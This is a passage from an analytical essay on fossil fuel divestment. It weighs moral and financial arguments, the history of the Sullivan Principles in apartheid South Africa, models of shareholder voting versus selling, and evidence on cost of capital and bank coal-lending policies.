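McKibben could appeal to trustees using science that was already widely accepted. He wrote that few people disputed the numbers, though nobody thought them exact, and the climatologist Tom Wigley told him that about 40 computer models gave much the same results. Even ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, accepted that warming was real, though he called it an "engineering problem" to which people would adapt. At Cambridge, Quigley and colleagues found broad agreement that emissions urgently needed to be cut, so supporters and opponents of divestment argued mostly about whether it would help.

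McKibben did not have to choose the limit either, because by 2012, 167 countries responsible for more than 87% of emissions had endorsed 2°C. Science alone could not have set that number, since how much warming to tolerate depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. The climatologist James Hansen thought 2°C was far too high. But a campaigner could show that burning the companies' reserves would exceed a limit governments had already accepted.

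Without a limit of this kind, campaigners could still have said that fossil fuels were dangerous and that companies should sell less, but not how much was too much. Any company could have answered that its own sales were within the safe amount. If scientists had also disagreed about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, each board of trustees would have had to settle that question itself. Far fewer boards could then have acted confidently on the same moral premise.

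### Stranded assets

Carbon Tracker's original report had appealed to investors' self-interest. If governments enforce the limit, companies won't be able to sell most of their reserves, which will become stranded assets, meaning property that loses its value sooner than its owners expected. *Unburnable Carbon* examined the 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies, together worth $7.42 trillion in February 2011. They could burn only 149 of the 745 gigatons in their reserves, and would have to write down the rest "if the 2°C target is rigorously applied".

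Campaigners often present this warning alongside the moral argument, but the two depend on opposite expectations. The financial warning holds only if governments enforce the limit, while the moral argument is that companies are wrong to bet that they won't, even though the bet may be profitable. McKibben acknowledged that if the world burns all the carbon, "investors will do fine". A trustee who sells only because of stranded assets should buy the shares back once she decides that governments won't enforce the limit, which is when the moral case against owning them is strongest.

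Evidence since 2021 has gone against the forecast. By that year, the reserves of listed companies held about 1,050 gigatons, almost 40% more than a decade earlier, according to Energy Monitor. Urgewald's *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026) found that institutional investors still hold more than $6.5 trillion in the shares and bonds of fossil fuel companies. Nadia Ameli, a professor of climate finance, told DW that the industry was "still very profitable". About 60 large banks put some $7 trillion into it between the Paris Agreement and 2024.

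None of this refutes Carbon Tracker's warning, which depended on governments rigorously applying the target, and they have not. But the warning is of limited use to a trustee who doubts they ever will. Nick Robins, then at the bank HSBC, dropped the condition when he told McKibben that stranding was certain to happen, as it had to film cameras and typewriters. He may still be right, since cheaper technology can strand an oil field without government action. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Emissions from oil are set to fall by 1.9% this year, but mainly because of the conflict with Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz, so the fall is weak evidence about long-term demand.

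### Who is responsible for the carbon

Drivers, airlines and power stations burn most of the fuel that oil and coal companies sell. McKibben admitted that nearly everyone benefits from cheap fuel, and that fighting climate change was therefore like building "a movement against yourself". Kemp and colleagues cite a finding that 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 can be traced to 100 companies. This doesn't settle whether producers or users are responsible, because such figures assign the emissions to whoever produced the fuel, and people disagree about whether to do that.

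A better answer is that customers and producers can both be responsible, and that some producers have worked to keep their customers dependent. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the government not to regulate carbon and suggested that people could "acclimatize" to a hotter planet. A commuter without a bus service has little choice about buying petrol, and a company that lobbies against a carbon tax helps keep it that way. This answer applies only to companies that lobby, so campaigners again need evidence about the particular company.

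The clearest difference between fossil fuels and tobacco is that the world needs energy. Smokers would be miserable for a few weeks if all cigarettes disappeared tomorrow, but if all fossil fuels disappeared, hospitals would lose power and many people would die. India's emissions are set to rise by 4.4% this year. The carbon-budget argument is compatible with all this, because it was never a case for ending fuel use at once. In 2012 the budget left room to burn a fifth of the reserves. The argument is against burning the rest and searching for more, so under it, a company that sold the fuel it already had and stopped exploring might not be doing anything wrong.

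Few fossil fuel companies have tried to become renewable energy businesses. Quigley and colleagues describe one medium-sized company that succeeded and earned its investors high returns, but BP and Shell had closed their solar businesses by the time McKibben wrote.

Governments and state-owned companies hold most of the reserves, and a university has no shares in them to sell. Carbon Tracker's 200 listed companies held 745 of the 2,795 gigatons, or about 27%. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep carbon in the ground by selling shares, and McKibben conceded that campaigners would need another strategy for state producers. The Production Gap Report finds that governments are still expanding production beyond climate limits. Yet the listed companies' reserves were larger than the 2012 budget, and the later figure of 1,050 gigatons is roughly equal to the current budget for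 2°C, so those companies could use up the budget even if every state producer shut down. State ownership doesn't affect the arguments from taint and benefit, since a shareholder in one company isn't excused because Saudi Arabia owns more oil.

A company's contribution to climate change can be measured even though it can't be matched to particular victims. A farmer who loses a field to the rising sea can't tell whose carbon was responsible, because carbon dioxide from every source mixes in the air. The sea might have taken the field even if ExxonMobil had never existed. But ExxonMobil's 40 gigatons equal nearly a year of the world's current emissions. It is harder to hold shareholders responsible, because they usually gave the company no money, so campaigners have to rely on the same account of ownership as with tobacco.

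### From Swarthmore to Harvard

In 2011 Hampshire College in Massachusetts became the first higher education institution to divest from fossil fuels. That year, students at Swarthmore began asking their college to sell its holdings in 16 American companies, the "sordid sixteen", because of their records on human rights and the environment. The Swarthmore students objected to how particular companies behaved, but McKibben's article gave campaigners a reason to reject the whole industry. Many institutions that later divested targeted the 200 companies with the largest reserves. McKibben urged students to copy the campaign against apartheid, and a group at Harvard began a campaign in 2012.

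350.org's *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015) records the early growth in divestment commitments. Later counts appear in Quigley and colleagues, Stand.earth's *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021), Kemp and colleagues, and CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025). The Divestment Database has the latest count.

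| Date | Institutions | Their total assets |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 181 | $50 billion |
| September 2015 | 400 | $2.6 trillion |
| December 2015 | More than 500 | $3.4 trillion |
| May 2020 | 1,195 | $14.14 trillion |
| October 2021 | 1,485 | $39.2 trillion |
| 2022 | 1,508 | $40.43 trillion |
| November 2025 | 1,667 | $40.76 trillion |
| August 2026 | 1,731 | No newer total |

These totals cover everything the institutions own or manage rather than what they sold. 350.org explained in 2015 that the amount sold was hard to track because some institutions disclosed much less than others. Many of the pledges are partial. The Dutch pension fund PFZW, which managed €161 billion in all, promised to sell its holdings in coal companies and reduce its other fossil fuel holdings. The insurer Allianz and the Californian pension fund CalPERS have pledged to divest only from coal.

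A few very large investors account for much of the total. Between May 2020 and October 2021, the list grew by 290 institutions and $25 trillion, an average of about $86 billion each. If every institution on the 2022 list had held 2.8% of its assets in fossil fuels, as Cambridge's fund did, together they would have held about $1.1 trillion in fossil fuels, and those with partial pledges would have kept some of that. The number of institutions is a better measure of the campaign's reach, though it is slightly too high because the Archdiocese of Armagh and the Methodist Church in Ireland each seem to appear twice.

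Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment ‘nearing tipping point’* (2024) found that nearly two thirds of universities in one of its rankings had said they would divest from carbon-intensive energy companies. Harvard resisted for almost ten years before its president, Lawrence Bacow, announced the change in an email to the university on September 9, 2021 (Goethe-Institut, *Fossil Fuel Divestment Works*).

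The students who accused Harvard in November 2026 of going back on its word cited both its reporting and its holdings. Hernandez and colleagues wrote that Harvard's investment managers published no climate report in 2025, and that the short one they released in October 2026 left out how much of the endowment was still tied to fossil fuel exploration and development. The students also pointed to the fund with a stake in a Californian oil producer and to a $225.4 million account that Harvard wholly owns and an outside firm appears to manage. The firm invests in oil and gas, pipelines and drilling, among other kinds of energy, but no public record shows which companies the account holds.

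The account is about 0.3% of Harvard's $68 billion endowment and may contain no oil companies, so the evidence about holdings is grounds for suspicion but does not show a broken promise. The complaint about reporting is much stronger, because Bacow had promised "greater transparency" about the emissions of Harvard's investment managers, and Harvard could answer most of the students' questions by publishing the figure it left out.

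## The case for keeping the shares, or selling only the worst

An investor who sells her shares in an oil company also transfers her votes to the buyer, who will probably care less about the climate, because people who object to oil rarely buy oil shares. Suppose owners with 30% of a company's votes want it to stop exploring. If they all sell, a resolution that would have won 30% of the vote wins almost no votes, and the managers have fewer critics to answer. Rink, Dumrose and Matheis (2025) found in *Consistency or Transformation?* that responsible investors own a substantial share of the world's listed companies but put less of their money into heavy emitters, so they lose influence over the companies with the most emissions to cut.

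The argument for keeping the shares assumes that shareholders use their votes and that the company can do what they ask. American companies in South Africa tested both assumptions.

### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Black Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. At his first meeting he spoke in favor of an Episcopalian bishop's resolution asking the company to leave South Africa. It won 1.29% of the shares voted (Seidman 2003, *Monitoring Multinationals*). By 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded any company to withdraw, The Harvard Crimson reported, so he changed tactics. In March 1977 he published a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, which twelve companies signed at first.

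The signatories promised to desegregate their workplaces, give equal pay for equal work, train and promote Black and other nonwhite employees, and improve their lives outside work, for example in housing and schooling. *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), from Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte, includes a seventh principle, added in 1984, that committed companies to work against unjust laws and customs. The original code did not require companies to recognize Black unions, though Sullivan soon added support for the right to join one.

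From 1977, Harvard and other universities adopted policies of holding shares only in companies that promoted reform in South Africa. Sullivan's code was the only standard they could find for judging this, so companies had a strong reason to sign it. By 1985, 112 of the 250 American companies in South Africa had signed.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories and published the results. It relied almost entirely on information from the companies and never asked their workers or unions. Managers soon noticed that donations to Black communities raised their grades, so they competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and nobody assessed whether the money did any good. Businesses complained too. Some spent more than $100,000 on the paperwork and still failed, according to The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*,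 and the program dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983.

The workplaces changed only a little. Between 1977 and 1993, the share of supervisors who were Black, colored (the South African term for people of mixed race) or Asian rose from 3% to 16%. Most Black workers stayed in unskilled jobs, and Seidman found no evidence that the gap between Black and white wages narrowed. Estimates of the community spending differ widely. Seidman put it at more than $15 million by June 1985, while The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* gave $200 million about a year later.

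Historians also disagree about whether the code helped unions. Seidman reports that signatories were no less likely than other foreign companies to call the police during a strike, and that when union activists in the mid-1980s were asked about the Sullivan Principles, they most often replied, "The what?" *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (Webb 2023) is more favorable. Alec Erwin, a former union leader, told Webb that South African unions targeted foreign-owned plants because unions abroad could press the parent company to recognize the local union, and Webb describes the code as a bargaining chip in such disputes. Both accounts could be right if the unions gained mainly from the parent companies' fear of bad publicity rather than from the code's requirements.

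In 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid. In June 1987, three days after the deadline passed, he called on the nearly 200 American companies operating there to leave within nine months. He still thought his principles had been "a catalyst for change", but said that "the main pillars of apartheid still remain" and that Black people could not vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. A council of 104 chief executives rejected his call and promised to keep following the principles without him.

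Sullivan had reached the limit of what owners can achieve by persuading managers. A carmaker that desegregated its canteen still could not give its workers the vote. Even the gains inside the factories could disappear if the company was sold. Reid Weedon, who ran the grading, described a local manager who raised his company's grade from the bottom to the top. The next day the American parent announced that it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

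Weedon's story supports keeping the shares, but the rest of the history supports it only if the investor is willing to sell. Companies signed because large investors might otherwise sell. An investor who had promised never to sell would have had little to bargain with except her share of that 1.29%.

### When voting beats selling

Shareholder votes could achieve far more than they did at General Motors if most owners cared a little about other people and the company had to obey the result. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) derives this from a mathematical model. A company does harm worth *h*, an amount everybody knows, and can avoid it at a cost of *d*. Cleaning up benefits society if *h* is greater than *d*. Each investor gives some weight, *λ*, to other people's welfare, and votes as if her vote will decide the outcome.

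Suppose a factory does $50 million of damage to its neighbors and a filter would cost $20 million. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $20 if it bought the filter. Everyone else would gain about $30 million, net of what the other owners pay. If she cares about other people's welfare 1% as much as her own, that gain is worth $300,000 to her, so she votes for the filter. She would do the same if she cared a thousand times less. An equally altruistic founder who owns 40% would lose $8 million, and the $38 million gain to everyone else is worth only $380,000 to him, so he votes against it. The model therefore favors small, diversified shareholders over large ones, which is the reverse of the usual view in corporate law.

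In the model in *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020), selling shares does worse than voting them. Selling lowers the share price, which can persuade some managers to clean up, but selfish investors then buy the cheaper shares. If 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies become clean, according to the paper's summary. Selling can also push a company into a clean-up that costs more than the harm. But if most investors are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling works better.

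The result depends heavily on the vote being binding. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier object in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2023) that shareholders currently have no such vote. Broccardo and colleagues accept that voting is hopeless where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, or where a company is privately held. Most small investors also show little interest in voting. When Vanguard, a large fund manager, let some customers choose how their funds' shares would be voted, only 2% of those eligible took part, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025). Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a green fund could attract responsible investors by voting on their behalf. Their paper makes a good case for giving shareholders more power, but is less useful to a trustee whose votes the managers can ignore.

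### Owning the whole market

A very large fund may have a selfish reason to vote for a clean-up. According to the universal-owner argument, a fund that owns part of nearly every company also bears the damage that one company does to others.

Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. A power company saves $100 million by polluting, and this costs farms, hotels and insurers $150 million. The fund gains $1 million and loses $1.5 million, so it should vote against the pollution even if it cares only about returns. If it sold its shares in the power company, it would still lose the $1.5 million and would no longer have a vote.

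The argument works well for climate change, because floods and droughts damage many kinds of business. It works badly when the victims own little and buy little. If the same pollution made poor villagers ill and cost other companies only $20 million, the fund would gain $800,000 overall and would have a financial reason to let the pollution continue. Broccardo and colleagues set the argument aside because they also wanted to analyze harm to people who aren't investors. A universal owner also has to pay for any campaign it runs, while every other owner shares the benefit.

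### What engagement has achieved

In the best-known campaign, a small investment firm called Engine No. 1 persuaded ExxonMobil's shareholders in May 2021 to elect three of its candidates to the board against management's wishes. The firm spent $30 million on the campaign and held $40 million of shares, according to Edmans and colleagues, so the shares would have had to rise by 75% for the stake alone to repay the cost.

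The vote changed ExxonMobil's board much more than its business. In 2022 the company announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the much larger emissions from burning the fuel it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate resolution off the ballot. It might have expanded even faster under its old board, but its shareholders had not turned it away from oil.

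Broader evidence is more encouraging. Saint-Jean (2025), in *Exit or Voice?*, studied American mutual funds and found that engagement generally works, particularly when directors are up for re-election. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, describes a study by Lowry, Wang and Wei of funds that advertise environmental and social goals. Some managers stood to earn noticeably higher fees if their holdings did well. They researched environmental and social questions more and voted more independently, and the companies they favored cut emissions at their sites. Emissions did not change significantly at companies favored by the other funds. An investor can't tell which kind of fund she has bought.

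Support from large investors can also fade. The share of environmental and social resolutions that won a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in 2021. But in 2022 BlackRock, the largest fund manager, opposed many climate resolutions, saying it did not consider them consistent with its clients' long-term financial interests.

Engagement has worked best on disclosure, targets and cleaner operations. Chambers, Dimson and Quigley (2019), in *To Divest or to Engage?*, credit the Church of England's investors with winning climate disclosures and commitments from some oil companies, though they warn that such changes are hard to attribute to any one owner. These gains matter when the harm comes from how a company operates, but much less when the harm comes from its product.

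Investors who sell may even help those who stay. *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?* (Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues, 2026) shows in a model that a fund which pays to clean up companies cannot survive on its own, because investors can enjoy the cleaner air without investing in it. But if other funds refuse to own dirty companies, such a fund can profit by buying them and cleaning them up.

### Why a blanket ban gives no reason to reform

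If investors will shun a company whatever it does, they give it no incentive to improve. Edmans and colleagues compare a ban on investing in a whole industry to paying a manager a flat salary regardless of performance. The ban may keep a dirty company smaller by making it harder to raise capital, but it does not reward the company for cleaning up. The alternative is conditional investment, in which a fund buys a company's shares only if the company reforms. This rewards reform but also helps the company expand while it is still doing some harm.

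Two hypothetical cement makers, North and South, are each worth $1 billion and emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year while a large fund bans the industry. If the fund bought shares in either company, that company's value would rise by $80 million and its business would expand by 10%. North can cut its emissions per tonne of cement by 30%, which would reduce its value by $50 million. South's plants are older, and the same cut would cost it $120 million.

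Under the ban neither company cleans up, and together they emit 200,000 tonnes. If the fund instead promises to buy whichever company cleans up, North gains $30 million by doing so. It grows by 10%, but its emissions fall to 77,000 tonnes. South would lose $40 million by cleaning up, so it doesn't, and the total falls to 177,000 tonnes. If North could cut its emissions per unit of output by only 5%, its growth would outweigh the improvement, its emissions would rise to 104,500 tonnes, and the ban would be better. In this example, the promise is better than the ban if the clean-up cuts emissions per unit of output by more than about 9%.

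But North's managers have to believe the promise. Once North has cleaned up, it emits 70,000 tonnes if the fund stays away and 77,000 if the fund buys. A fund that cares only about emissions will therefore break its promise, and managers who foresee this won't clean up. A fund that also wants profits has a reason to buy, so its promise is easier to believe. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, reform therefore happens only when the investor's social concern is neither too weak nor too strong. Different versions of their paper reach different conclusions about whether companies should disclose more. Disclosure makes reform easier to reward, but it also makes the share price reflect the cost of reform more fully, which discourages managers from reforming.

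A fund can make its promise more believable by writing it into its rules. Britain's financial regulator has a label, Sustainability Improvers, for funds that hold companies with a credible prospect of becoming sustainable. Such a fund must invest at least 70% of its assets in line with its sustainability objective and have a plan for companies that don't make enough progress.

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, argue that moving money out of dirty industries can raise emissions. Cleaner equipment costs a lot now and pays back over years, so a company facing expensive capital has more reason to keep its old plant. They calculate the effect for one dirty and one clean company, each with $35 billion in annual sales, when the dirty one has to pay one percentage point more for capital. Total emissions rise by 83,720 tonnes if the two are in different industries,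 such as cement and software, where customers can't switch from one to the other. If they compete in the same industry, emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes because customers switch to the cleaner company.

This supports selling only the worst companies in an industry, but both effects are tiny, at 0.18% and 0.04% of the roughly 46 million tonnes the two companies emit between them. Some economists also doubt that selling shares can raise the cost of capital by close to a percentage point.

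### Choosing whom to exclude

Investors who want to exclude only some companies need criteria for choosing them. The University of Birmingham's *Deciding what to invest in* defends engagement by arguing that an investor who divests has no say in how companies are run. The university still excludes some companies because of their industry, products, sources of revenue or human rights record.

| Rule | Example | How a company can get off the list | Main weakness |
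|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | Birmingham holds no fossil fuel companies directly | Leave the industry | Does not reward a partial clean-up |
| Share of revenue | Birmingham bars tobacco distributors above 10% of revenue | Shrink or sell that business, or grow elsewhere | Spares large companies that do a lot of harm |
| Worst products | A Cambridge working group recommended a ban on coal and tar sands in 2018 | Stop making those products | The fund may own almost none; Cambridge already had negligible holdings |
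| Largest companies | Campaigners' list of 200 coal, oil and gas companies | Become smaller | Treats careful and careless companies alike |
| Conduct | Yale's ruling on ExxonMobil and Chevron | End the harmful practices | Needs investigation and judgment |

A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much a company depends on a product, not how much of it the company sells. If a fund excludes companies that earn more than 30% of their revenue from coal, it can keep a mining company with $50 billion in revenue, a tenth of it from coal, but must exclude one that earns $100 million, all from coal. The company it keeps sells fifty times as much coal. The fund could fix this by also limiting the total amount of coal a company can sell.

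Companies can also get below a threshold by selling their mines. Powell reports that Duchin, Gao and Xu followed 1,105 American plants that changed owners between 2000 and 2020 and found no detectable fall in toxic pollution after the sales. The sellers' environmental ratings rose sharply, and the buyers tended to face less scrutiny.

The rule should depend on whether a company can do less harm without leaving its business. Edmans and colleagues think a complete ban may suit controversial weapons, whereas conditional investment may suit fossil fuels because oil companies can develop clean energy. That seems optimistic, since few oil companies have changed their business. A more realistic condition would be that a company stops opening new fields, which would also answer much of the carbon-budget objection. The British bank Lloyds adopted a similar rule for lending in October 2022, when it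 announced that it would not finance new oil and gas projects.

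## Whether withdrawing money puts financial pressure on its target

Selling a company's shares does not directly take money from the company. It therefore puts financial pressure on the company only if it lowers the share price and the price stays low long enough to change what the company can afford.

### From a lower share price to a cancelled project

In the earlier tobacco example, a fall in the share price from $30 to $24 raised the company's cost of capital from 8% to 10%. Suppose the company is considering a $100 million factory that would earn $9 million a year indefinitely. Those earnings are worth $112.5 million at 8% ($9 million divided by 0.08) but only $90 million at 10%, so the factory is worth building only at the lower rate. A factory that cost the same but earned $20 million a year would be worth building at either rate. A higher cost of capital stops projects that were barely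 worth doing, and a very profitable company may have few of those.

If divestment lowers a company's share price, bargain hunters may bid it back up. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* (2015), an excerpt from a New Yorker article, contrasts divestment with a consumer boycott, in which a customer who switches from Coca-Cola to Pepsi reduces Coca-Cola's revenue.

Part of the fall in price can last because of risk. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a market in which some investors refuse to own polluting companies. The remaining investors have to hold all of the polluters' shares, so each bears more of the risk that those companies do badly. Suppose ten investors each own $1 million of a coal company. If two refuse to hold it, the other eight must own $1.25 million each, and they will take the extra $250,000 only at a lower price.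 If the fall in price costs the owners more than a clean-up would, the company has a reason to clean up and win the two investors back.

### How large the effect is

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates the effect of divestment in the American stock market. Its formula depends on three quantities: the share of the market's money that belongs to investors who divest, the fraction of companies they divest from, and how closely the returns of those companies follow the returns of the rest.

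A standard model of investors who dislike risk combines these quantities as follows:

Rise in cost of capital ≈ P × d × (1 − ρ²) × s ÷ (1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of money held by investors who refuse to own certain companies, so *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) is the ratio of their money to that of the investors who remain to buy the shares. The fraction of companies they refuse is *d*. The correlation between the returns of the refused companies and the others is *ρ*. If the two groups always rose and fell together, *ρ* would be 1, the remaining investors could swap one group for the other without extra risk, and the effect would be zero. *P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. This version of the formula assumes that the refused companies' shares are about as volatile as the market.

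Berk and van Binsbergen put *s* at less than 2% and *d* at about a quarter, and found the correlation very high. With a correlation of 0.93 and a *P* of 6%, both chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Share of money that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Extra yearly cost of $1 billion in new capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 percentage points | $41,000 |
| 10% | 0.02 percentage points | $225,000 |
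| 50% | 0.2 percentage points | $2 million |
| 80% | 0.8 percentage points | $8.1 million |

Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate, 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), is almost the same as the figure in the first row. No company would cancel a billion-dollar mine over an extra $40,000 or so a year in financing costs. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that divestment would have a significant effect only if the divesting investors held more than 80% of the market.

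They also checked this against share prices, using the index that Vanguard's social index fund, the world's largest, follows. The index adds and drops companies as their social and environmental ratings change. Joining or leaving it had little effect on a company's share price or cost of capital.

Universities can exert even less financial pressure than socially conscious investors as a whole. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff calculated that if American university endowments, worth about $1 trillion, had 3.3% of their money in fossil fuels and sold all of it, they would sell about $33 billion. Investors traded an average of $516 billion of American shares a day in 2023, so this is about 25 minutes of trading. That comparison makes the sale look a little too small, because much of the daily trading is in shares bought and resold the same day, whereas somebody has to hold the universities' shares permanently.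 But $33 billion is only about 0.5% of the $6.5 trillion that institutional investors hold in the industry's shares and bonds. Every university committee report that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reviewed concluded that the divestment under consideration would have no effect on the targeted activity.

Managers may still react to investors even when share prices hardly move. Companies choose projects using their own estimate of their cost of capital, which some of them disclose on conference calls. *Climate Capitalists* studied these disclosures and found that greener and browner companies gave similar figures until 2016. After that, as sustainable investing surged, the greener companies reported a lower cost of capital than the browner ones. This is some of the best evidence against the near-zero estimate, because a manager who believes that capital has become more expensive will cancel projects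 whether or not the belief is correct. Sustainable investing may not have caused the gap, however. The Paris Agreement came into force in 2016, so investors may have wanted a higher return from polluters because they expected stricter climate laws.

*Influence without Activism*, a study of American public pension funds, found that companies cut their emissions when environmentally minded funds owned more of their shares. The funds do not seem to have proposed more resolutions or voted against more directors, so managers may have been trying to please their owners. If so, an investor who sells gives up some influence even if she never used her votes.

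### Share prices during the South African boycott

By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested over South Africa, along with American states and cities. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) looked for signs of financial pressure in share prices.

They used event studies, which compare how a share moved when news came out with how it would normally have moved. Suppose the market rises by 1% on the day a pension fund announces that it will sell its shares in certain companies, and shares in one of those companies rise by only 0.4%. The researcher attributes the difference of 0.6 percentage points to the announcement, and averages over many companies and announcements to reduce the effect of chance movements.

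Teoh and colleagues found that pressure from legislatures and shareholders had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations. The same was true when companies left the country voluntarily, and South Africa's financial markets hardly reacted. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares after it left.

Their explanation was that the companies did very little business in South Africa. If a carmaker earned 1% of its profits there, losing that business would reduce its value by roughly 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement. The result is therefore good evidence that divestment did not punish such companies, but much weaker evidence about what their departure cost South Africa. The lack of movement in South African markets is more damaging to the leverage argument, because those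 markets should have fallen if investors had expected the campaign to seriously harm the economy.

Event studies can't detect very small effects. For example, a rise of 0.44 basis points in an 8% cost of capital would take less than two cents off a $30 share. They also miss the effect of news that investors expected. If everyone had known for a year that a state would divest, the price would have moved before the vote. A campaign that gradually weakens a company over ten years has no single day to study, and a bank that declines to renew a loan without announcing it may never appear in the data. Share prices also can't show whether a campaign made voters and legislators more willing to impose sanctions.

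### The banks in 1985

In July 1985, as an uprising spread through the townships, the South African government declared a state of emergency in parts of the country. At the end of the month Chase Manhattan, one of the largest American banks, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other foreign banks followed. The borrowers needed dollars to repay the loans, and the rand fell steeply. In late August the government closed the stock and currency markets. On September 1 it froze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt, more than half of what the country owed abroad.

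The banks could do this much damage so quickly because they had lent most of the money for a year or less. A borrower that owes $1 billion in one-year loans has to repay all of it within the year. If the same debt were due in equal parts over twenty years, the borrower would have to repay only $50 million in the first year, and lenders might be more willing to lend by the time the rest fell due.

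No sale of shares had put comparable pressure on South Africa, but it is doubtful how much credit the divestment campaign deserves. Chase feared for its money, and leaving for that reason alone isn't divestment in the sense used here. Protesters had targeted Chase over South Africa since the 1960s, which may have made a small and troublesome part of its business easier to give up. The uprising and the emergency were probably more important, since the bank had put up with the protesters for twenty years.

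The freeze also weakened the banks' position. They could threaten to call in their loans only while South Africa was willing to repay them, and after the freeze they had to negotiate new repayment schedules. South Africa found it hard to borrow abroad for the rest of the decade and had to run trade surpluses to pay down its debt, which held back its economy. The government did not begin to dismantle apartheid in earnest until 1990.

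### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Kevin Ball, finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, said in 2020 that its banks supported it very well, but in 2023 he said that coal producers were finding it increasingly difficult to raise outside money. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) cites both remarks in its introduction and identifies 82 banks that published policies restricting coal finance between 2014 and 2021. These banks had previously provided about 60% of the industry's debt.

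The policies vary widely. Green and Vallee drew up a list of possible deals and scored each policy by the share it would ban. MUFG, a Japanese bank that ruled out financing new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines, scored 0.14. Barclays, which also phases out general loans to companies that depend on coal, scored 0.93.

Coal companies might have wanted to borrow less at the same time as banks adopted their policies, so comparing the companies before and after would show little about the policies' effect. Green and Vallee dealt with this in two ways. They first compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year, and found that banks with strict policies lent significantly less. They then measured each company's exposure to the policies through the banks it had used from 2009 to 2013, before any of the policies existed. A company that had raised 80% of its debt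 through a bank that later became as strict as Barclays, and the rest through a bank with no policy, would have an exposure of 0.74. A company that had used only a bank like MUFG would have an exposure of 0.14.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between companies, reduced yearly debt issuance by 20%. The effect was larger for small companies, mining companies and companies that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found little sign that the companies replaced the money by borrowing from other banks or selling shares. Exposed owners were also more likely to close coal power plants after the Paris Agreement, and the plants they kept open emitted less.

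Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies cut emissions by one gigaton between 2015 and 2021. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons, roughly what the world now emits in five days. That is a large cut for a set of lending rules, but plant-level estimates can miss electricity that other coal plants generate instead, and world coal production kept growing.

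Other studies of lending found much smaller effects. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined banks' earlier policies against mountaintop removal, in which companies blast off the top of a mountain to reach the coal. The policies did not meaningfully change average lending or mining, although larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. Haushalter and colleagues concluded that banks had announced the policies under pressure and to look greener. Green and Vallee also cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop certain kinds of business. The borrowers replaced all the lost credit, because only a few banks were involved.

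These results are compatible. A borrower can go elsewhere if only a few banks restrict lending, and it can keep borrowing from a bank that ignores its own policy. It has far more trouble when the lenders that used to supply most of its industry's debt adopt restrictions and enforce them. But Jamet and Bousquet studied 111 banks in 31 countries and found that their coal exit strategies were mostly partial and that they still financed coal companies heavily.

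### When dearer capital makes a company dirtier

If divestment did raise a polluter's cost of capital, then by Hartzmark and Shue's argument the polluter would have more reason to keep its old plant. For example, a cement maker might have to choose between keeping its old kiln, which will bring in $8 million a year, and installing a cleaner one that will bring in $4 million next year and 4% more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 8%, both choices are worth $100 million. At 9%, the old kiln is worth $89 million and the cleaner one $80 million, so the company keeps the old kiln.

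Hartzmark and Shue tested this on company data from 2002 to 2020. They sorted companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest fifth. A heavy emitter's emissions per dollar fell when shares in its industry did well, which makes it easier to raise money, and rose when they did badly. They left each company's own shares out of its industry's figure, so that investors' approval of a clean-up could not explain the result. Emissions hardly changed at the cleanest companies, which are mostly in insurance, healthcare and finance and have little left to cut.

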